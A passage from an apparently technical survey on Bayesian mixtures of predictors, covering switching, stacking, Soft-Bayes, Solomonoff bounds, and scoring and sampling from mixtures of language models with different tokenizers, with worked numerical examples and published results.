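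This guarantee can hardly be improved. If the ten components always predict different symbols with certainty, each sequence of components produces a different text, and the argument that gave the ln N lower bound applies to the sequences. The logarithm of the number of sequences with exactly ten switches is 147 nats, so no method can guarantee a smaller extra loss than that. About 123 of the 147 nats come from choosing the ten switch positions among a million tokens.

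Each switch therefore adds about 15 nats to the bound. Switching lowers the bound overall if the next component's loss is more than 15 nats below the previous component's by the time of the following switch. With a difference of 0.05 nats per token, this takes 300 tokens. If no switch lowers the bound, using fixed share instead of an ordinary Bayes mixture adds about 10 nats to it over the million tokens.

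The best α depends on the number of switches, which nobody knows in advance. Volf and Willems's method averages over all values of α, which adds at most about 8 nats here. But Koolen and de Rooij note that its running time grows with the square of the text's length, so it suits only moderately small data sets. Mourtada and Maillard instead use α = 1/t at token t, which requires no tuning or extra computing but raises the bound from 149 to 177 nats.

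Switching adds this little regret only because log loss is mixable. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives the regret of fixed share over T rounds as order m ln(NT) for mixable losses and order $\sqrt{Tm\ln(NT)}$ for losses that are merely bounded. Ignoring constant factors, these come to 161 and 12,700 in the example.

In a pool of two million models, just identifying the next component would add 14.5 nats to the loss at each switch. This is wasteful if the best sequence keeps returning to the same three models. In 2002, Bousquet and Warmuth avoided this by mixing in weights from earlier times as well as current ones, so that a component that once did well gains weight more quickly than one that never did. Mourtada and Maillard extended the method to pools that grow.

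### Do real data reward switching?

Balsubramani (2026), in *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time*, measured how much switching between forecasters could reduce loss on four real data streams: household electricity demand, regional electricity demand, the load on a transformer, and a set of share prices. The components were eight simple forecasters, such as "the same as last time" and "the same as a week ago", with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A few switches chosen with full knowledge of the data would have reduced the loss by only 0.0005 to 0.0014 per round compared with the best single forecaster. On artificial data whose best forecaster changed at set times, the reduction was 0.284 per round.

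When Balsubramani divided each real stream into four equal segments, the same forecaster was best in all four. None of the tested algorithms, including fixed share, beat the best single forecaster on any real stream. With unlimited switches, the possible saving rose to between 0.09 and 0.23 per round, but reaching it took between 5,000 and 27,000 switches. The forecaster with the best recent record changed 432 times per thousand rounds in the share prices and only 15 times in the regional demand data, yet the possible savings on the two streams were similar.

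Four streams and eight simple forecasters provide little evidence about language models, and a document that moves from prose to code seems more likely to have long segments with different best predictors. Anyone with a record of each model's loss on each token can easily repeat the measurement by computing how much the best sequence with m switches would have saved and comparing that with a penalty of about 15 nats per switch.

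### Why the weights collapse when a blend would predict better

A *fixed blend* averages the components' predictions with the same weights $a_i$ at every token. The difference from a Bayes mixture is the order of adding and multiplying:

$$\text{Bayes mixture: } \sum_i w_i \prod_t p_i(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \qquad\qquad \text{fixed blend: } \prod_t \sum_i a_i\, p_i(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Suppose a coin toss for each token decides which of two models gives the correct token probability 0.9 and which gives it 0.1. Each model loses 0.105 nats on half of the tokens and 2.303 on the other half, for an average of 1.20. An equal blend always gives the correct token probability 0.5, so it loses 0.69 nats per token. It does much better than either model because it never gives the correct token a probability as low as 0.1.

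The Bayes mixture starts as an equal blend of the two models, but its weight usually shifts almost entirely to one of them, even though they are equally good. Each token multiplies the ratio of the two weights by 9 or by 1/9, so the logarithm of the ratio takes a random walk with steps of 2.2. After 10,000 tokens, the logarithm is typically in the hundreds, positive or negative, and there is about a 98% chance that one model has more than 99% of the weight. The mixture's total loss is within 0.69 nats of the better model's, as the theorem guarantees, but about 5,000 nats above that of a fixed equal blend.

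If one model really is better, its share of the mixture's weight grows faster. An advantage of 0.01 nats per token makes the odds in its favor about 22,000 to 1 after 1,000 tokens. Even this model may predict much worse than a blend of the models.

In the gambling story, the Bayes mixture divides the pound into pots at the start and never moves money between them. The pot that grows fastest eventually holds almost all the money. The fixed blend moves money between pots after every symbol to restore the original shares.

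Waxman and colleagues explain the collapse by comparing what the two methods optimise. The Bayesian weights behave as if they maximised $\sum_i w_i \ln p_i(x_{1:n})$, a weighted average of the components' total scores. Putting all the weight on the component with the highest total score always maximises this average. The score of a blend is $\sum_t \ln \sum_i a_i\,p_i(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, and the weights that maximise it may well use several components.

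The collapse is correct if one of the components generated the data, because the weights then concentrate on that component. In the example, the mixture's two hypotheses are that the first model generated all the text and that the second model did. Both are false, and Bayes' rule can only shift weight between them.

### Stacking and portfolio selection

Statisticians call the search for the best fixed blend *stacking*. In 2018, Yuling Yao and colleagues proposed the Bayesian version, which chooses the weights that maximise the blend's total log probability on held-out data. With enough data, these weights minimise the KL divergence from the true distribution to the blend. Waxman and colleagues study an online version, which adjusts the weights after every observation.

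They point out that this is exactly the problem of *portfolio selection*. Treat each component as a stock whose price is multiplied each day by the probability the component gave to that day's outcome. An investor who rebalances daily to keep a fraction $a_i$ of the money in stock $i$ multiplies their wealth each day by $\sum_i a_i\,p_i(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. The logarithm of their final wealth is minus the blend's total log loss. So a method that earns nearly as much as the best such portfolio, however prices move, also predicts nearly as well as the best fixed blend.

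Cover's universal portfolio, from 1991, is a Bayes mixture in which every possible blend is a component. There are infinitely many blends, but similar ones predict similarly, so those close to the best one have a useful amount of weight between them. Koolen and de Rooij bound the regret relative to the best blend by

$$\frac{N-1}{2}\ln\frac{n}{\pi} + c,$$

where c does not depend on the length of the text. For two components and a million tokens, the first term is 6.3 nats, and for ten components it is 57. In the example with two opposite models, the equal blend saves more than 6 nats within 15 tokens.

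The average over all blends is hard to compute. With two components, Koolen and de Rooij's method takes time proportional to the square of the text's length. With more, it has to keep a weight for every way of dividing the tokens among them. Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019) suspect in *Soft-Bayes* that no method can achieve logarithmic regret on arbitrary data in time proportional to the number of components.

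### Soft-Bayes

An older and faster method, *exponentiated gradient*, multiplies each component's weight by $e^{\eta\, p_i/M}$, where $p_i$ and $M$ are the probabilities that the component and the blend gave to the token that occurred. It overreacts when a component suddenly starts predicting well. Suppose a component with weight 0.001 gives the correct token probability 0.9 while all the others give it 0.001. The ratio $p_i/M$ is then 474. With $\eta = 0.1$, this one token raises the component's weight to almost 1, and the loss may be huge if the component is wrong about the next token.

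Orseau and colleagues constructed a case with two components that always disagree. If η is large, the weights swing sharply and the regret becomes very large. If η is small enough to prevent that, the method hardly learns, and its regret grows almost in proportion to the length of the text.

Their own update, Soft-Bayes, is

$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i\left(1-\eta+\eta\,\frac{p_i}{M}\right).$$

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule. A smaller η slows learning, which keeps the weights from collapsing. The blend's probability M is at least $w_i p_i$, so one token can raise a weight by at most η. Even a component that gave the outcome probability zero keeps a fraction 1 − η of its weight, whereas Bayes' rule would eliminate it permanently. In the case above, the suddenly successful component's weight rises from 0.001 to 0.048 under Soft-Bayes with η = 0.1, and to 0.47 under Bayes' rule.

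Soft-Bayes is related to the trick for late arrivals, which treats an absent component as if it made the same prediction as the mixture, $M$. Soft-Bayes does this partially for every component. Its update is equivalent to Bayes' rule with each component's prediction $p_i$ replaced by $(1-\eta)M + \eta\,p_i$, so the component's own prediction gets a weight of only $\eta$.

If one sets η according to the length of the text, the regret relative to the best fixed blend is at most $2\sqrt{nN\ln N} + \ln N$ on any sequence. For ten components and a million tokens, this is about 9,600 nats, or 0.0096 per token. This bound is far larger than Cover's 57 nats, but the update needs only one pass over the components and no lower limit on their probabilities. For the two opposite models, the bound is about 2,400 nats over a million tokens, while the equal blend saves 510,000 nats.

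However, slower learning weakens the guarantee for a single component. The bound becomes (ln N)/η, which with the same setting is about 4,800 nats instead of 2.3. Waxman and colleagues avoid choosing between the two guarantees by running the ordinary Bayes mixture and an online stacking method side by side and combining them with a second Bayes mixture. The regret relative to the best component is then at most ln N + ln 2, or 3.0 nats for ten components, and the guarantee relative to the best blend worsens by only 0.69 nats. The components make their predictions only once, so with language models the extra computing is negligible.

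Orseau and colleagues use the same idea to avoid choosing η. For a million tokens, a Bayes mixture over about 20 copies of Soft-Bayes, each with half the η of the one before, adds about 3 nats. They also give a version with a form of fixed share, which can follow a blend whose weights change occasionally. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) combines copies of a learner that started at different times, and derives bounds for k switches that grow only as k times the squared logarithm of the text's length. But those bounds assume a limit on how steeply the loss can change with the weights. For log loss, this rules out blends that give the outcome a probability close to zero, the cases Soft-Bayes was designed for.

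### Tests of online stacking

Waxman and colleagues tested online stacking against the Bayes mixture on several kinds of data. In an artificial regression problem, the outcome depended weakly on 15 variables. When each of the 15 components used only one variable, the Bayes mixture put its weight on a single component, and stacking predicted far better. When one of the components was the true model, stacking did nearly as well as the Bayes mixture, which had correctly put its weight on that component.

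The advantage was smaller but clear for five neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, which differed only in their random starting values. It was also clear for eight models of stock market volatility. In both tests the Bayes mixture concentrated nearly all its weight on one component.

Online stacking did not always beat the Bayes mixture, although Waxman and colleagues write in their introduction that it significantly outperformed the mixture "in all cases tested". With 100 volatility models, the average log-likelihood per step, where higher is better, was 3.46 for exponentiated gradient, 3.44 for the Bayes mixture and 3.31 for Soft-Bayes. They attribute the weak Soft-Bayes result to the short series of about 1,000 steps. The theory supports this explanation, because the Soft-Bayes regret bound for 100 components and 1,000 steps is 1.4 nats per step, which is too loose to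 be a useful guarantee.

The researchers used two robotics data sets to test what happens when conditions change. On one of them, Kuka #1, exponentiated gradient scored 0.56, below the Bayes mixture's 0.61, even after they had modified it to prevent severe instability. Soft-Bayes scored 0.70, a Bayes mixture that gradually discounted old evidence scored 0.69, and a stacking method designed for changing conditions scored 0.73. All three beat the best fixed blend chosen with hindsight, which scored 0.66, so adapting over time helped here, unlike on Balsubramani's four streams. But discounting also keeps the weights from collapsing, so the discounted mixture's improvement over the ordinary Bayes mixture may come partly from blending.

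These experiments support stacking when no component is close to the truth and the series is long compared with the number of components. The differences were sometimes tiny. On a data set about aircraft elevators, for example, the Bayes mixture scored −0.59 and all four stacking methods scored −0.58.

### All computable predictors

Solomonoff's pool of all computable predictors includes every computable blend of its members and every sequence of switches between them that a program can specify. The table compares its bound with those for a finite pool of ten components and a text of a million tokens.

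| Predictor to be matched | Bound on regret | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| The best single component | ln N | 2.3 |
| The best sequence with ten switches (fixed share) | ln N + m ln((N−1)/α) + (n−1−m) ln(1/(1−α)) | 149 |
| The best fixed blend (Cover's method) | ½(N−1) ln(n/π) + c | 57 + c |
| The best fixed blend (Soft-Bayes) | 2√(nN ln N) + ln N | 9,600 |
| A trained network with 7 billion parameters (Solomonoff's mixture) | program length in bits × ln 2 | 78 billion |

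The last figure assumes that the program lists the network's parameters at 16 bits each. A shorter program might exist, but nobody knows how much shorter. The bound is useless for any text of ordinary length. Guessing uniformly among 32,000 possible tokens has a loss of 10.4 nats per token, so even a uniform guesser would need 7.5 billion tokens to fall 78 billion nats behind a perfect predictor.

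The finite pool's constant is so much smaller because the network is already trained, so the constant only includes the information needed to identify it in a list, not to describe it. But the guarantee for Solomonoff's mixture also covers much shorter programs that learn as they predict, such as one that trains a network on the text and so needs no stored parameters. If that program is 100 kilobytes long, its constant is about 550,000 nats.

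Solomonoff's pool also contains corrected versions of every predictor, and the proof by Cohen and colleagues uses this property. For each model in the pool, another behaves identically until some specified event and differently afterwards. If describing the change takes Δ extra bits, the modified copy has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's prior weight.

Suppose a component predicts a person perfectly except that it always expects the wrong spelling of their name, which adds 3 nats of loss each time they sign a message. If adding 400 bits to the program fixes this, the correction adds 277 nats to Solomonoff's bound once. A finite pool without the corrected version keeps incurring the loss at every signature, and the total exceeds 277 nats after 93 signatures. Fixed share and stacking add certain combinations of components to a finite pool, but neither can correct a mistake that all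 the components make.

A mixture over a finite pool thus dominates only its own components and the combinations of them that the designer has built in. For these, the inequality $\xi(x) \ge w_i\,p_i(x)$ holds for every sequence of any length, as it does for Solomonoff's mixture, and usually with a much larger constant $w_i$. If one of the components is the person's true distribution, the total expected KL divergence over an unlimited future is at most $\ln(1/w_i)$, by the same steps as before.

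For a distribution outside this set, there may be no constant bound on the mixture's excess loss. For example, suppose a person says yes with probability 0.9, and a pool's two components predict yes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.99. The Bayes mixture converges to the second component and loses 0.14 nats per answer more than a predictor that uses the person's true probability. A blend with weights of 0.23 and 0.77 matches the person exactly, so stacking removes almost all of this loss in the long run. If the two components predict 0.6 and 0.7 instead, no blend can predict more than 0.7, and the mixture's expected excess loss is at least about 116 nats after 1,000 answers and 1,160 after 10,000. Solomonoff's mixture includes a short program that predicts yes with probability 0.9, so its excess loss would be at most a constant set by that program's length.

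## Scoring and sampling from a mixture of trained language models

Running a Bayes mixture of language models involves scoring, which uses what the person has written to update the components' weights, and sampling, which produces new text in the person's place. Neither requires running the models at the same time. But the ln N bound no longer holds under some common shortcuts, such as keeping the weights fixed while the mixture generates text.

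### Scoring the person's text

A component's log weight is the logarithm of its prior weight plus the log probability it gave to everything the person has written so far. Each component can therefore process the text separately. A computer with room for only one model can load eight of them in turn, keep a running total for each, and then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

The totals have to stay in logarithms. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, measured a loss of 2.67 nats per token for the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on English text. At that rate, a 1,000-token email has a probability of about $e^{-2670}$, while the smallest positive double-precision number is about $e^{-745}$. The weights depend only on differences between the totals, so a program can subtract the largest total from all of them before converting back to probabilities.

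The file compressor *Nacrith* (2026) mixes a language model with an n-gram model, which predicts from counts of short token sequences. The language model starts with a weight of 0.85 and the n-gram model with 0.15. After each token, the program adds η times each model's log probability for that token to the model's log weight. With η = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and apart from a warm-up of 100 tokens, the mixture's total loss on a file exceeds the language model's by at most −ln 0.85, or about 0.16 nats. With a smaller η, the bound rises to about 0.16/η nats.

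### Sampling by drawing one component

The direct way to sample from the mixture is token by token. The program averages the components' probabilities using the current weights, draws a token, updates the weights by Bayes' rule and repeats. As in the proof of the bound, the probabilities of successive tokens multiply to the mixture's probability for the whole text x:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(x).$$

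The right-hand side also describes a much simpler procedure, which is to draw one component with probability equal to its weight and sample the whole text from it. A given text has the same probability under both procedures. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) points out the same equivalence for an agent's actions, where the simpler procedure is known as Thompson sampling.

Suppose one component always writes "Monday 7 July", another always writes "Tuesday 8 July", and each has a weight of one half. Each would write its own number even after the other's day. Drawing one component produces each date half of the time. Sampling token by token does the same, because once the program draws "Monday", the first component has all the weight and the number must be 7.

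If the program freezes the weights at one half, it chooses the number independently of the day, so half of its texts contain "Monday 8 July" or "Tuesday 7 July", which neither component would write.

### The cost of frozen weights

With frozen weights, the probability of each token is at least $w_i$ times the probability that component i gives it. Over n tokens these factors multiply, so the guarantee becomes

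$$L_{\text{frozen}} \le L_i + n\ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The worst-case extra loss is ln(1/w) per token instead of in total. For a component with a weight of 0.1 and a text of 1,000 tokens, this is 2,303 nats instead of 2.3. The worst case occurs in the dates example, where the frozen mixture loses ln 2 on the day and another ln 2 on the number.

Freezing the weights gives the fixed blend of the previous section. This can be a sensible choice, because the blend can predict better than any of its components, but it is no longer the Bayes mixture. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) notes that averaging token probabilities generally gives sequences different probabilities than averaging over whole sequences does. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that most earlier methods for combining language models average token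 probabilities, and so sample from a biased approximation of the whole-text mixture.

The probability that text from the whole-text mixture has a given feature is the weighted average of the components' probabilities for that feature. Chan and colleagues apply this to correct answers. If two equally weighted models answer 60% and 80% of questions correctly, their mixture answers 70% correctly, and no choice of weights can raise it above 80%. For imitation, this means the mixture never produces text to which every component assigns probability zero.

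Drawing one component at random works well for generating text but poorly for forecasting. If two equally weighted components give the next token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the mixture loses 0.69 nats, while a forecaster who draws one component and announces its prediction loses 1.20 on average. Blanchard (2023), in *Prediction with expert advice under budget constraints*, notes that the constant regret bounds fail for forecasts made this way, even on average. This does not affect an imitator, which only produces text, because the probability of that text already averages over the draw.

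### The imitator's own text is not evidence

Suppose a pool gives equal weight to two components, one that models the person as a vegetarian and one that models them as a meat eater. The program randomly draws the second component, which orders a steak. The order gives no information about the person, but if the program scored it as though the person had written it, the weight on the meat-eater component would rise from one half to nearly one.

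Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Without that knowledge, the model can only pick a box at random. If it then treats its pick as the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked, although the correct probability is one half. To fix this, they treat the model's own actions as interventions, which affect what happens next but are not evidence about anything the expert would have known beforehand.

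Cohen and colleagues use this rule for online imitation. Their history records who chose each action, and only the demonstrator's choices affect the weights:

$$w_i(h) \;\propto\; w_i \prod_{k\,:\,\text{person chose } a_k} p_i(a_k \mid h_{<k}).$$

The imitator's messages remain in the history $h_{<k}$, because the person's later messages may respond to them.

This rule is compatible with updating the weights while the mixture generates text, because those updates only track which component is generating it, so that "Monday" leads to 7. The program should discard them once the text is complete. Suppose it kept them, and the component it drew generated 1,000 tokens to which it gave 0.5 nats more log probability per token than the other component did. Its log weight would rise by 500 nats relative to the other's. If the other component actually predicts the person better by 0.5 nats per token,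 the person would have to write another 1,000 tokens to cancel that gain.

An imitator may write several messages before the person writes again. If the program draws a new component for each one, the imitator may say it is vegetarian in the first message and order steak in the second. With a single draw, the mixture gives a series of messages at least $w$ times the probability that a component of weight $w$ gives it. With $k$ separate draws, that guarantee falls to $w^k$. It is better to keep the same component until the person writes again, and then to update the weights and draw again.

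Even with clean weights, a component network that has its own earlier messages in its context may still treat them as evidence about the person. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that further training on the correct distribution removes such delusions and takes little compute compared with the original training.

### Models with different tokenizers

Models from different developers usually divide text into different tokens. One model might have a single token for "Tuesday" while another uses "Tues" and "day". After "See you", the first model assigns a probability to "Tuesday" and the second assigns one to "Tues", so a program cannot average their next-token probabilities entry by entry.

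Feeding one model the other's tokens doesn't work either. Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025), in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, give the example of the prompt "111+11=12", which should be followed by a 2. Llama 3 has a single token for "122", so its tokenized text never contains the token "12" followed by the token "2", and the model will not predict the 2. Hayase and colleagues found that OLMo 2 gives "ld" a probability of only 0.0005 after "Hello wor", although it gives " world" 0.03 after "Hello". When they used the model in this naive way to predict one character at a time, its loss was 6.94 bits per character, compared with 0.85 for ordinary token prediction.

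Their own method, ByteSampler, converts a model into one that predicts the next *byte*, the unit in which computers store text (one byte for an English letter). It applies to tokenizers that use byte-pair encoding, the most common type, which builds tokens by merging adjacent pieces of text in a fixed order. For a text that ends in "hypot", the method works as follows:

1. It lists every valid token sequence that covers the text, including those whose last token runs past the end, as a token for "hypothesis" would. A sequence is valid if the tokenizer could actually produce it.
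2. It multiplies the model's token probabilities along each sequence.
3. It groups the sequences by the byte that comes next, adds up the probabilities in each group and divides by the total.

A sequence is valid exactly when each pair of neighbouring tokens is valid, so only the last few tokens are undecided. Without the restriction to valid sequences, the list would grow exponentially with the length of the text. On random 100-character excerpts, the method processed 24.2 tokens on average, compared with 23.5 for ordinary tokenization. An older exact method without the restriction would have needed about $2\times10^{30}$ tokens. ByteSampler's loss was 0.87 bits per character, close to the original model's 0.85. The conversion is exact except for the small probability that a model gives to invalid sequences.

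An earlier exact method by Phan and others was much slower. In the tests for *TokSuite* (2025), it took several hours on 40 examples, while a standard evaluation took a few minutes. Even with ByteSampler, writing byte by byte is slow, because an English token in these tests had about 4.5 characters. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) therefore converts the models to the largest set of tokens they all share. Combining models this way was about as accurate as combining them byte by byte and took less computation, although the paper's fast algorithm is only approximately lossless. Phan and colleagues convert one model's predictions directly into another's vocabulary. This is exact and takes little computation if the second vocabulary consists of the first one's earliest merges. For other pairs, the choice is between a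 slow exact calculation and a faster approximation.

### Mixing whole documents

A mixture over whole documents needs no conversion. To score a document, each component computes the document's total log probability using its own tokens. To write one, the program draws a component at random, and that component generates the whole document in its own tokens. In the prediction game, each round's outcome is now a complete document, and the total regret over all the documents is still at most ln N.

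The totals are comparable because a complete text has the same probability however one divides it into tokens. *Byte Language Models* (2026) proves this for any tokenizer whose output determines the original text. Losses per token are not comparable. OLMo 2's loss was 2.67 nats per token, or 0.60 nats per character after conversion, which is nearly the same loss in different units. A program that updated the weights with average losses per token would favour models with short tokens.

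Each score should include the end-of-document marker, so that every component assigns a probability to the same complete text. A model can also produce the same text through several token sequences. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) defines a model's probability for a text as the total probability of all these sequences, while the usual score counts only the tokenizer's standard sequence. The bound still holds relative to the usual score, because adding the omitted probability could only lower the mixture's loss.

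If the person has already written part of a document, the text may stop in the middle of a token. ByteSampler can correct the first token after that point, and the component model can then continue normally. Blending models, or switching between them within a document, still requires common units, but using fixed share to switch only between documents doesn't.

### Zero probabilities

A single zero probability can permanently eliminate a component from the mixture. Neural language models normally give every token some probability, but many programs sample from a truncated version of the distribution. In *top-p sampling*, for instance, the program keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of, say, 0.95, and gives the rest probability zero.

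If 2% of the tokens a person writes fall outside a component's truncated list, a 100-token message has an 87% chance of containing at least one of them, which gives that component an infinite loss. Scoring with the full probabilities avoids the infinite loss, but the bound then applies to a different predictor from the one generating the text. Changing the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens more or less dominant, creates a similar mismatch. The program should score each component with the same distribution it samples from.

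A small uniform *floor* prevents zeros. With a vocabulary of V tokens, one replaces each component's prediction p by

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{V}.$$

This raises the loss on a token by at most −ln(1 − ε), or about ε. With ε equal to one in a million, the total loss rises by at most about 1 nat per million tokens. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, no token's probability falls below $10^{-11}$, so a component loses at most about 25.3 nats on a single token, and its weight can recover after a mistake.

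The floor also makes the imitator write about one random token per million. Leaving the floor out when sampling avoids this, and for a 1,000-token text it changes the probability of any event by at most 0.001.

Adding a uniform predictor to the pool as an extra component raises the other components' loss bounds even less. With a weight of one in a million, it adds only a millionth of a nat to each bound, however long the text. But a component that gives probability zero to a token that occurs still loses all its weight permanently. Once every language model has done this, the uniform predictor has all the weight, and the mixture loses 11.5 nats on every later token.

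### Components that keep learning

The proof of the bound uses only the components' predictions, so a component may change between predictions. The n-gram model in *Nacrith*, for example, builds its counts from the file the program is compressing. A developer could similarly fine-tune a component every night on the person's latest emails. The component must predict each email before training on it, or its score will partly measure memorisation.

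The bound compares the mixture with the predictions the component made, including its poor early ones. A component that improves late may therefore take a long time to regain weight. The developer can avoid this by adding the improved version as a new component, with some of the prior weight reserved for it.

All components should learn from all of the person's text. If only the selected component can learn in each round, the others may never become as good as they could have been. *Learning to Use Learners' Advice* (2017) constructs three sequences of losses for this situation, and every selection method's average regret stays above zero on at least one of them. In one case, the regret is at least 0.04 per round, however many rounds there are.

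### Computing costs

Scoring a text takes one pass through each of the N components, and each pass can process all the tokens in parallel. Writing is slower because each token depends on the ones before it. With eight components of equal size, a 1,000-token reply takes 1,000 passes if one component writes it and 8,000 if the program averages the predictions of all eight at every token. Averaging also requires all eight models to be available at once, and *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* notes that fitting them on one graphics processor can be hard.

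Dropping components that have lost nearly all their weight saves further computation. In the realizable case, the true component has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever falling to a millionth of its prior weight, so a program that drops components at that point will almost certainly keep the true one. This guarantee doesn't hold if the person's distribution is not in the pool, because a component that predicts badly at first may become the best one later.

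For very large pools, even one pass per component may take too much compute. *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (2013) considers a learner that can consult only some of its components in each round, such as an investor who has to pay every financial adviser. Saad and Blanchard (2021), in *Fast rates for prediction with limited expert advice*, give another example, trained predictors that take a lot of compute to run. They prove that, for independent data from a fixed distribution, consulting two components per round is enough to make the excess loss shrink in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ rounds. With only one, it can shrink no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case.

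*Constant regret for sequence prediction with limited advice* (Saad and Blanchard, 2023) extends this to arbitrary sequences. In each round, the method draws two components at random according to their weights and predicts the average of their predictions. It then observes the loss of one of these two and of m − 2 others chosen at random, where m is the largest number of losses it may observe per round. Because it observes each component's loss only occasionally, it scales up the loss differences it observes. For m of at least 3, the regret relative to the best of N components is of order (N/m) ln N, regardless of the number of rounds. If the learner observes only one component per round, the worst-case regret over T rounds is at least of order $\sqrt{NT}$.

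With 1,000 components and ten observations per round, (N/m) ln N is 691, compared with ln N = 6.9 when the learner observes every component. Ignoring constant factors, evaluating a hundredth of the pool makes the bound about a hundred times larger.

The comparison is less favourable for language models. A network must process all the preceding text to predict one token, so skipping a component saves much computation only if the program skips it for a whole document. The theorem also requires bounded losses, and its regret bound is roughly proportional to the largest possible loss. With the floor described above, the loss on a 1,000-token document can be as high as 25,000 nats, so the worst-case guarantee is far too weak to be useful. For a pool of eight or even a hundred models, it makes more sense to score every document with all of them.

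### Access to probabilities

Scoring requires the probability that a model gives to text someone else wrote. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate it, and the byte-level experiments used open-weight models, including OLMo 2, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* points out that token-level averaging is impossible if a developer offers a model only through an interface that hides token probabilities.

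The program can still draw such a model and have it write text, because sampling doesn't require access to the probabilities. But the program cannot use the person's text to update the model's weight. An interface that reveals only the few most likely tokens causes the same problem whenever the person's next token is not among them.

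## What mixtures of trained predictors have achieved in tests

The ln N bound limits how far a mixture can fall behind its best component, but a developer can't tell from it whether the mixture will predict better than a single model trained with the same effort. Researchers have tested mixtures on text since the 1990s. In most of the successful systems, the improvement came largely from something other than the Bayes mixture, and several of these systems depart from Bayes' rule in ways that remove the guarantee.

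Most of the papers report *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means a loss of ln 20 = 3.00 nats per token, the same loss as guessing uniformly among 20 tokens. Lowering perplexity by 1% reduces the loss by about 0.01 nats per token.

### From suffix trees to file compressors

Pereira, Singer and Tishby (1996) mixed *suffix trees* in *Beyond Word N-Grams*. Each tree predicts the next word from the longest run of recent words it has stored. After "and the first", a tree might give "time" probability 0.6 and "boy" 0.2. After other words, it might look back only one word.

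The pool contains every tree up to a chosen depth, far too many to list. As with fixed share, a suitable prior makes the sum over them easy to compute. For each stored context, the program keeps one number, the posterior probability that the tree stops there instead of extending further back. After each word, it updates only the numbers along one path.

If the prior odds of stopping are even, each node shallower than the maximum depth halves a tree's prior weight. The mixture's regret relative to a tree with 1,000 such nodes is therefore at most 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. The bound applies to this system while it keeps updating, even though the trees' word counts change as they process more text.

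Pereira and colleagues compared the mixture with the single most probable tree, freezing the weights and counts after training on 15% of each text. With a maximum depth of five, the mixture's perplexity on the Bible was 139.0, against 142.7 for the tree. On *Paradise Lost*, the mixture's perplexity was 739.3, against 747.5 for the tree. These differences amount to 0.03 and 0.01 nats per word.

Pereira and colleagues write that a weighted ensemble generally does much better than any of its members. This can be true of a mixture with fixed weights, but not of a Bayes mixture that keeps updating its weights.

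Continued learning made a much larger difference than mixing. When the system kept updating as it processed *Paradise Lost*, its perplexity was 209 instead of 739, although the two runs did not score the same words. The poem has a single author, so this test is closer to predicting one person than tests on newspapers or web pages are.

Later file compressors mixed many more predictors. Matt Mahoney's PAQ programs predict each bit of a file with hundreds of specialised models and blend the predictions with neural networks. Byron Knoll's cmix uses more than 2,000 such models and a recurrent neural network. *Nacrith* reports results on enwik8, a common test file containing 100 million bytes of Wikipedia. PAQ8px, a version of PAQ, compresses it to about 1.27 bits per byte and cmix to about 1.17, compared with 2.92 for the everyday compressor gzip. On the much shorter *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*,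 PAQ8px and cmix reach only 1.73 and 1.63 bits per byte, because their models have less text to learn from.

The ln N bound doesn't apply when a neural network blends the predictions. A developer could restore a guarantee by using a second Bayes mixture to combine the network's output with that of any single model, as Waxman and colleagues did for stacking.

### Experts for different kinds of text

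*DEMIX Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model with eight experts, each trained on one kind of text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. The experts share the network's attention layers, but each has its own feedforward layers, which process each token position separately.

The researchers then tested the model on eight other kinds of text, including tweets, contracts and computer code. The model uses the text so far to estimate how well each expert fits, and weights the experts by Bayes' rule. It works in blocks of 1,024 tokens. The table shows the average perplexity for the smallest and largest models, with sizes in parameters per graphics processor.

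| Method | 125 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Best single expert for each kind of text | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| Equal, fixed weights | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| Bayes' rule, uniform prior | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| Bayes' rule, prior updated after each block | 21.9 | 17.1 |
| Bayes' rule, prior estimated from similar text | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| One ordinary network, equal data from each kind of text | 25.3 | 17.1 |

At the smallest size, the best weighting of the experts had a loss 0.30 nats per token lower than the best single expert and 0.17 lower than an ordinary network. At the largest size, the advantage over the ordinary network almost disappeared.

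Weighting also helped on the kinds of text the experts had trained on. For the smallest model, perplexity was 17.8 with estimated weights, against 18.4 when the researchers specified which expert to use. The categories overlap. For Reddit comments, for example, the program put about 80% of the weight on the Reddit expert, 11% on the web-text expert and 8% on a news expert.

A Bayes mixture can beat the best single expert in this test if its weights return to the prior at the start of each block, because a different expert can then get most of the weight in each block. Within a block, the mixture still can't beat that block's best expert.

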